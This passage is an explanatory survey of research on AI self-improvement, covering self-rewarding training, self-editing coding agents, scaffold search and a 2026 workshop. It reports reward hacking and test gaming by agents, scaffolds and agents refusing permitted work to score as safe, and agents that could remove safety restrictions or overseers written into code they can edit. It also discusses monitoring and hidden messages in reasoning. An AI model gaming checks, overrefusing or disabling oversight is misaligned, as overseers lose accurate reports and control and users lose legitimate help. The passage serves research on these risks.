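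The early success may also be partly due to the choice of model. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) compares several models and finds that majority voting helped only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which, like the model in the original experiments, specialises in mathematics. The majority answer of a mathematics model is often correct before training, so voting rewards correct answers more often. The general model Qwen2.5-3B improved on science questions at first but collapsed after 500 training steps. Rewarding a model for its confidence in its own answers led to collapse in every setting.

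Two papers at ICLR 2026 proposed fixes for the collapse. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, in *Co-rewarding*, blamed it on taking the training signal from a single view of the problem, which allows consistent answers to be treated as correct. *RESTRAIN* uses the whole spread of a model's answers and penalises overconfident answers and problems on which the votes are badly split. Without any correct answers to train on, it came within 0.4 points of training with them. It also raised one model's score on AIME 2025 by 140.7% in relative terms; a rise from 5% to 12% would be about as large. The penalties reduce the harm from a weak majority but offer less protection against a mistake that the model makes consistently, because nothing in its answers reveals the mistake.

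### A theory of where improvement stops

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, modelled the gradual levelling-off that Song et al. had observed. They follow two quantities during training. Us is the model's uncertainty about a single answer it has sampled, and Uv is its uncertainty about the answer it selects from several samples after scoring them. Lower values are better. The difference between them, G = Us − Uv, drives both:

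dUs/dt = −αE and dUv/dt = −βE, with E ≈ kG − b

Here t is training time, α and β are the rates at which the solver and the verifier improve, and k and b are constants in a straight-line approximation. Sun and colleagues assume that α is larger than β, so the solver catches up. The gap then shrinks exponentially, and the solver's uncertainty levels off at

Us(0) − (α / (α − β)) × (G(0) − b/k)

If Us starts at 1.0 and Uv at 0.8, α is three times β, and b is zero, both end at 0.7. If Uv starts at 0.6 instead, both end at 0.4. A model that begins as a much better judge than solver therefore has more room to improve.

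Sun and colleagues found that the curves fitted their experiments with several models. But the curves show a model's uncertainty, which the researchers calculate from the probabilities it gives its own answers, and a model can be almost certain and still wrong, as when it answers "1" to everything. They also assume that solver and verifier both improve throughout, so the equations describe a plateau and cannot predict a collapse.

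They then extended the theory to cases where the model has limited access to a different verifier. This access raises the level the model finally reaches, and its timing during training matters little. On this account, a model that has stopped improving needs better judgement from outside. In their setting that judgement comes from a stronger model, so whether the process relies on human input depends on how the stronger model learned to judge.

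### Training a verifier with reference solutions

In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan (2026) used a model's own judgements to train it to judge better. A model that overlooks the flaw in a plausible solution can often find it when given a correct solution to compare. They therefore used the same model as both teacher and student. The teacher sees the problem, an attempted solution and the reference solution, and writes a verdict with comments. The student sees only the problem and the attempt, and learns to match the teacher's output so that it can work without references after training. Training also rewards the student for accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones.

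The main tests used Qwen3-8B on difficult DAPO problems. The model attempted a problem, the verifier commented, and the model revised its solution, for up to 20 rounds. On the "hard" problems, which the model originally solved less than 20% of the time, final accuracy was 27.4% with the trained verifier and 20.6% with an untrained one. The doubling reported in the abstract is the best case. On the "hardest" problems, which the model had failed in all 32 attempts, the trained verifier brought accuracy to 5.5%, while Qwen3-32B, which is four times larger, reached 2.7% without a verifier. The effect was much larger on science questions, where accuracy on the hardest ones rose from 1.5% without verification to 21.0%.

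The untrained verifier's scores rose from round to round while accuracy did not improve, a familiar symptom of reward hacking. When both verifiers accepted answers at the same rate, those the trained one accepted were three to five times as likely to be correct. Training also helped small verifiers, and one with 4 billion parameters reached 26.4% on the hard problems, almost as good as the trained 8-billion-parameter verifier. A weaker model can therefore usefully check a stronger one if it has been trained to do so.

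Wu and Raghunathan next trained the generator to use the comments, starting from a version that ordinary reinforcement learning could no longer improve. On the hard problems, the accuracy of its first attempts, before any comments, rose from 36.7% to 47.7%. The same amount of additional ordinary reinforcement learning brought no improvement.

A further comparison shows how much the reference solutions contributed. The figures combine both groups of problems.

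| Training of the generator | First attempt | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 23.7% | 30.4% |
| With its own untrained comments | 29.8% | 39.4% |
| With the trained verifier's comments | 31.2% | 43.3% |

Most of the improvement came from practice in revising after criticism, without reference solutions. But all three versions were rewarded for matching the known correct answer, so the method still needs an answer key for the training problems. Unlike an earlier system, it does not need people to grade a verifier's comments. Wu and Raghunathan left open whether it extends to programming and open-ended reasoning, where a reference may be only one of many good answers and a sound attempt can look nothing like it.

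## Agents that rewrite their own code, and their safety, 2025 to 2026

Changing the scaffold, which is the software around an AI agent's model, can also improve the agent without any training. An agent that writes software can therefore work on its own scaffold. Three of the workshop's six contributed talks dealt with improving scaffolds automatically.

### A coding agent that edits itself

Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, started with an agent that could open and overwrite files, run commands and hand parts of a job to sub-agents. They then ran this loop for 15 rounds:

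1. Test the current version on a set of benchmark tasks and store the results in an archive.
2. Pick the version with the best results so far.
3. Have that version study the archive, choose one improvement and write it into its own code, which produces the next version.
4. Return to step 1.

"Best" meant the highest value of

U = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − cost/$10) + 0.25 × (1 − time/300 seconds)

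The score runs from 0 to 1, and neither of the last two terms can fall below zero. Running out of time halves U. The formula gives a lot of weight to speed and low cost. An agent that solved every problem but spent $10 and took nearly five minutes on each would get about 0.5, the same as an agent that gave up immediately every time. Scores rose in the experiment, so the agent did not move towards giving up. However, people had decided how much accuracy was worth in money and time.

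The main test was a random set of 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to real Python projects. The run cost about $7,000 in model fees.

| Benchmark | First version | Best version | Last version |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (50 tasks) | 17% | 53% | 51% |
| LiveCodeBench, programming puzzles (50 tasks) | 65% | 71% | 71% |
| Editing files | 82% | 96% | 91% |
| Finding where code defines a name | 35% | 43% | 40% |

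A score near 50% on only 50 tasks has a margin of error of about 14 points. Three consecutive versions scored 44%, 27% and 53% on SWE-bench Verified, so the best of 16 scores is partly due to luck. Still, six of the last seven versions reached at least 44%, so most of the rise is probably real.

The starting score was also low for the models used, mainly Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At first the agent could edit a file only by rewriting all of it, which often took too long under the five-minute limit. It soon wrote itself tools for editing selected lines. Much of the early gain came from saving time in this way, and less from solving harder problems.

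In their survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), Zhou, Hu and colleagues recommend comparing an updated agent with its unmodified predecessor on tasks not used in the update. Robeyns and colleagues used the same 50 tasks to choose versions and to report the result. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Having seen problems in training cannot alone explain the rise from 17% to 53% in Robeyns and colleagues' results, since every version used the same models. Faulty tests are a more direct problem for the self-improvement loop, because they can lower the score of a version that has solved a problem correctly.

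The agent improved little on AIME mathematics problems and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. It averaged 76% at the start, although one of its components, the reasoning model o3-mini, scored 87% on AIME and 79% on GPQA when used alone. In many runs the main agent just passed the question to o3-mini. Robeyns and colleagues suspected that the agent's added reasoning steps interfered with a model already trained to reason.

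They argued that people could keep such a system safe by watching it. A web page shows everything the agent does, and a second model, the overseer, reviews the work every 30 seconds and can send a warning or stop the agent. They thought an agent with fixed weights would find it difficult, though not impossible, to hide messages in its written reasoning. They also proposed adding safety tests to the benchmarks, so that each version would have to pass them before editing the next, but their benchmarks measured only capabilities. They said observation alone would be "clearly inadequate" if the weights changed as well.

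Another weakness of the design is that the overseer was part of the code the agent could rewrite. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) warns that an agent may remove safety restrictions written into its scaffold. It recommends keeping safeguards where the agent cannot edit them and reviewing new code before use.

The workshop talk on architecture search presented Archon, a more restricted system that assembles a scaffold from ready-made parts. These parts include sampling several answers, ranking them, merging the best and having a model criticise the result. An automatic search tries different combinations and keeps those that score well. Unlike the coding agent, Archon cannot invent a new tool, but people can more easily predict what its search might produce.

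### Selecting scaffolds for safety

In *AgentBreeder*, Rosser and Foerster (2025) made safety part of the selection. They began with seven scaffolds designed by people, including one in which several copies of a model debate. In each of 20 generations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote ten new scaffolds by altering a good one or combining two. Robeyns and colleagues would not count this as self-improvement, because they reserve "self-improving" for agents that edit themselves, and the model designing the scaffolds never changed.

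Each scaffold received one score for capability and one for safety. The search grouped similar designs and, within each group, kept every scaffold that no other beat on both scores. For example, if three scaffolds in a group scored 80 and 40, 70 and 60, and 65 and 50, the search would keep the first two and drop the third, because the second beats it on both. This preserves several trade-offs between capability and safety without requiring anyone to decide how much capability a point of safety is worth.

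Rosser and Foerster measured capability with the DROP (reading comprehension), MMLU (general knowledge) or GPQA test. To measure safety, they had each scaffold answer prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, and a model judged the answers using yes-or-no questions based on Anthropic's principles for its Claude models. The table compares the scaffold they selected in each run with the best starting scaffold in each column.

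| Run | Capability: best at start | Capability: selected | Safety: best at start | Safety: selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 78.0% | 62.0% | 40.8% | 86.0% |
| MMLU | 81.6% | 84.0% | 40.8% | 84.4% |
| GPQA | 32.4% | 36.8% | 40.8% | 49.2% |

The abstract reports an average safety gain of 79.4%, with capability maintained or improved. That figure is the average of three relative increases, two of more than 100% and one of about 21%. The selected scaffold was less capable on DROP than six of the seven starting scaffolds. The paper's largest capability gain, 21% on GPQA, came from a different scaffold, which did much worse on a test of helpfulness.

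The helpfulness test was meant to catch scaffolds that gained high safety scores without being useful. One scaffold reached 95.2% on safety, but its helpfulness was 43% lower. Rosser and Foerster found that scaffolds could score well on safety by refusing any question outside their speciality, and they excluded such scaffolds from the selection. The search had revealed a flaw in the safety score, but people had to add the second test and decide to reject the result. Rosser and Foerster also used the same method to search for scaffolds that make a model less safe, so that they could study its weaknesses.

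*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested how scaffolds affect safety, using 60,112 scored evaluations of six leading models, each used directly and in three common scaffolds. The type of scaffold explained 0.5% of the variation in results, while the choice of benchmark explained 15.1%. Two of the scaffolds lowered measured safety by less than a point. The third, map-reduce, which splits a task among several model calls and combines their answers, lowered it by 7.3 points.

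Much of that drop may come from the change in the form of the question. When map-reduce splits up a multiple-choice question, most of the calls never see the answer options, and Gringras found that removing the options changed scores by roughly 5 to 20 points on otherwise identical questions. The drop is also an average, and the effect varied widely between models. On a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

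These results do not refute AgentBreeder. Gringras tested three standard scaffolds on bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and needless refusal, whereas Rosser and Foerster chose the best of about 200 scaffolds at resisting harmful requests. A search can find an unusual design that has a larger effect, even if ordinary ones make little difference. But the results weaken any general claim that a scaffold is safe, since its effect can reverse with another model. They also cast doubt on relying on a single safety score. In Gringras's data, replacing the model judge with a program that looks for typical refusal phrases would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings. The two papers also classify TruthfulQA differently, as a measure of helpfulness in AgentBreeder and of safety in Gringras's study.

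### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Robeyns and colleagues had noticed that an agent's early ideas shaped its later ones, so a poor start could hold back a whole run. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, May 2025) tackled this by changing which version of the agent edits itself. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are practically impossible for a real AI system, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues tested each change on coding benchmarks instead.

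Their system keeps every version that runs and can still edit code. Any of these can become the next parent, but versions with high scores or few descendants are more likely to be chosen. A mediocre version can therefore lead to a good one many steps later. The chosen parent reads the logs of its own test runs, proposes a feature and adds it to its code.

Over 80 rounds, the best score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which has tasks in several programming languages. The system did better than a variant in which the original agent made all the edits, which suggests that the improved agents were also better at improving agents. It also beat a variant that always built on the latest version, so the archive helped too. Zhang, Hu and colleagues found that the new features carried over to other models and benchmarks, which is better evidence of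 real progress than a higher score on the tasks used for selection.

The method assumes an agent that solves more coding tasks is also better at rewriting itself. This is plausible when the same model does both, as it did for SWE-bench Verified. For Polyglot, o3-mini solved the tasks and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rewrote the agent, so the scores are weaker evidence of the ability to rewrite.

People wrote the first agent and the rules for choosing parent agents and deciding which versions to keep. The system could not change these rules. People also supplied the benchmarks and manually removed unsolvable tasks from SWE-bench. The underlying models stayed fixed. Zhang, Hu and colleagues left it to future work to let the system alter its search rules or train its own models.

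### Higher scores without better programs

When agents select code by its test score, they also keep code that raises the score without improving real performance. In *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, an earlier study included in *SpecBench* (2026), Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues at the company Weco AI measured how often this happens. Their agents repeatedly revised a program using feedback from a test that was easy to run, and the researchers compared the results with those from a more realistic test. In 73.8% of the optimisations on KernelBench, where the task is to speed up code for graphics processors, the score on the easier test improved but real performance did not. On ALE-Bench, a set of algorithm problems, this happened in 46.8% of the optimisations.

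These agents were improving programs they had been asked to write. Zhou and colleagues would call that solving a task, and reserve "self-evolving" for agents that change themselves and reuse the change later. The danger could be greater for a self-editing agent, because a trick that becomes part of its scaffold can affect every later task.

In one experiment, by contrast, reward hacking became less frequent as an agent rewrote its own code. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes an agent that rewrote its scaffold over many rounds, with versions kept or discarded according to a numerical grade. The researchers then measured reward hacking on KernelBench tasks, which were not used in the selection. The rate was 55% for the original agent, 39% for an intermediate version and 32% for a later one. An agent designed by people had a rate of 39%.

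Selecting for a score therefore does not always make an agent more likely to cheat. Selection may have favoured habits, such as careful checking, that also reduce cheating, but the researchers could not say which changes were responsible. An unexplained improvement is hard to rely on, because later rewrites could undo it without affecting the score. A rate of 32% is also far too high to accept the agent's results unchecked.

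### When a safe program becomes unsafe

Tests can also go out of date. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies programs that must check whether a user has permission before acting. An agent trying to make such a program more efficient might have it store the answer and check again only when the user's access token changes. This is safe until the service introduces delegated permission, which someone else can withdraw without changing the token. The program then keeps acting after permission is withdrawn, even though it passed every earlier test.

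GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3 Coder each optimised such programs in 24 separate runs. After four generations, the researchers changed the permission rules and added tests for them. Under the new rules, 22 of the 24 programs optimised by GPT-5.6 Sol were unsafe. The programs optimised by Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to refuse permitted work, and those optimised by Qwen3 Coder remained correct. The original programs, which checked permission every time, still worked.

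The researchers then continued all 72 runs under different policies. They varied whether a program had to pass the new tests before the agent could edit it, and whether it had to pass them before the system could use it.

| Tests for the program being edited | Tests for the program in use | Unsafe at the end | Fully correct at the end | Unsafe on new combinations of events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
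| Old | Old | 22 | 32 | 23 |
| New | Old | 22 | 32 | 23 |
| Old | New | 0 | 72 | 2 |
| New | New | 0 | 72 | 0 |

Checking only the program being edited did not change the outcome. The agent often wrote a correct replacement, but the unsafe program stayed in use because it kept its higher score from the old tests. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found the same failure when they used the Darwin Gödel Machine's own code for choosing parents and managing the archive, together with another system, OpenEvolve. In 22 of 48 runs, old scores kept unsafe programs in use up to the hundredth round, even though every affected archive contained a correct program. Rescoring the archive with the new tests fixed the problem on those tests in all 48 runs, but a few programs still failed on new combinations of events.

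Rejecting bad code does not guarantee safety either. Many systems keep the current program if no new proposal passes, even when the current one has also failed. In a separate experiment where the rules stayed the same, this happened in 14 cases, and the unsafe program stayed in use in all of them. Returning to the original program restored safety every time. The original can become unsafe if the rules change, so Zhang, Wang and colleagues recommend going back to a version that passes the current tests, or pausing if there is none.

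In the main study, agents using either full testing or this kind of rollback still ended with correct programs that cost over 43% less to run than the originals, not counting the cost of testing. But people wrote the new permission rule into the tests; the agents did not discover it. Without those tests, every policy would have continued to approve the unsafe programs.

### The 2026 workshop on recursive self-improvement

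By 2026, researchers were increasingly using the term "recursive self-improvement" for a process in which AI helps to improve AI and the better system then contributes to the next improvement. ICLR held a workshop on it in Rio de Janeiro in April 2026, with 110 papers. None of the nine organisers, who included Schmidhuber, had organised the 2025 workshop. Jeff Clune, a co-author of *Darwin Gödel Machine*, was among the speakers and panellists.

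The call still covered learning from rewards and from a model's criticism of its own work, and it kept the non-archival format and the track for tiny papers. It dropped the argument about a shortage of human text. It described self-improvement as "a concrete systems problem", with questions about what changes in a system, when and how it changes, and where the system operates. The topics included changes to memory, tools and whole architectures as well as model parameters, and changes made after a system had entered use.

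The organisers also dropped "without human supervision" from the title. They asked for "governed" updates, monitoring and rollback, which give people ways to control the process. Safety had not been on the 2025 call's list of topics, but it was now one of six main themes, with particular attention to long-term stability and the risk that an update makes a system worse. The organisers did not accept papers written by AI, though authors could use AI-generated systems and experiments if they disclosed them.

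### How much people still steered at Google DeepMind

Recursive self-improvement at a leading laboratory is much broader than one agent editing its scaffold, since AI can help with every stage of building the next model. In October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found that AI was automating parts of research and development at Google DeepMind, with people still involved, but had not significantly accelerated the whole process. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) reported that AI wrote most of the production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google attributed Argon's unusually high score on its internal capability index to more computing power and organisational investment.

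In an interview published on 29 November, however, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the interview was with the *Financial Times* and followed the release of four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November.

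The two accounts are partly about different things, since AI can help greatly with particular tasks without greatly speeding up the whole process. If coding takes a fifth of a project's time and AI makes it twice as fast, the project takes only 10% less time. The interview also came three models later, so the situation may have changed. The accounts still differ on what drove recent progress, and the October report is based on measurements, while the interview gives an executive's judgement. According to Faisal, Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the loop could run on its own, and said that people would continue to oversee it.
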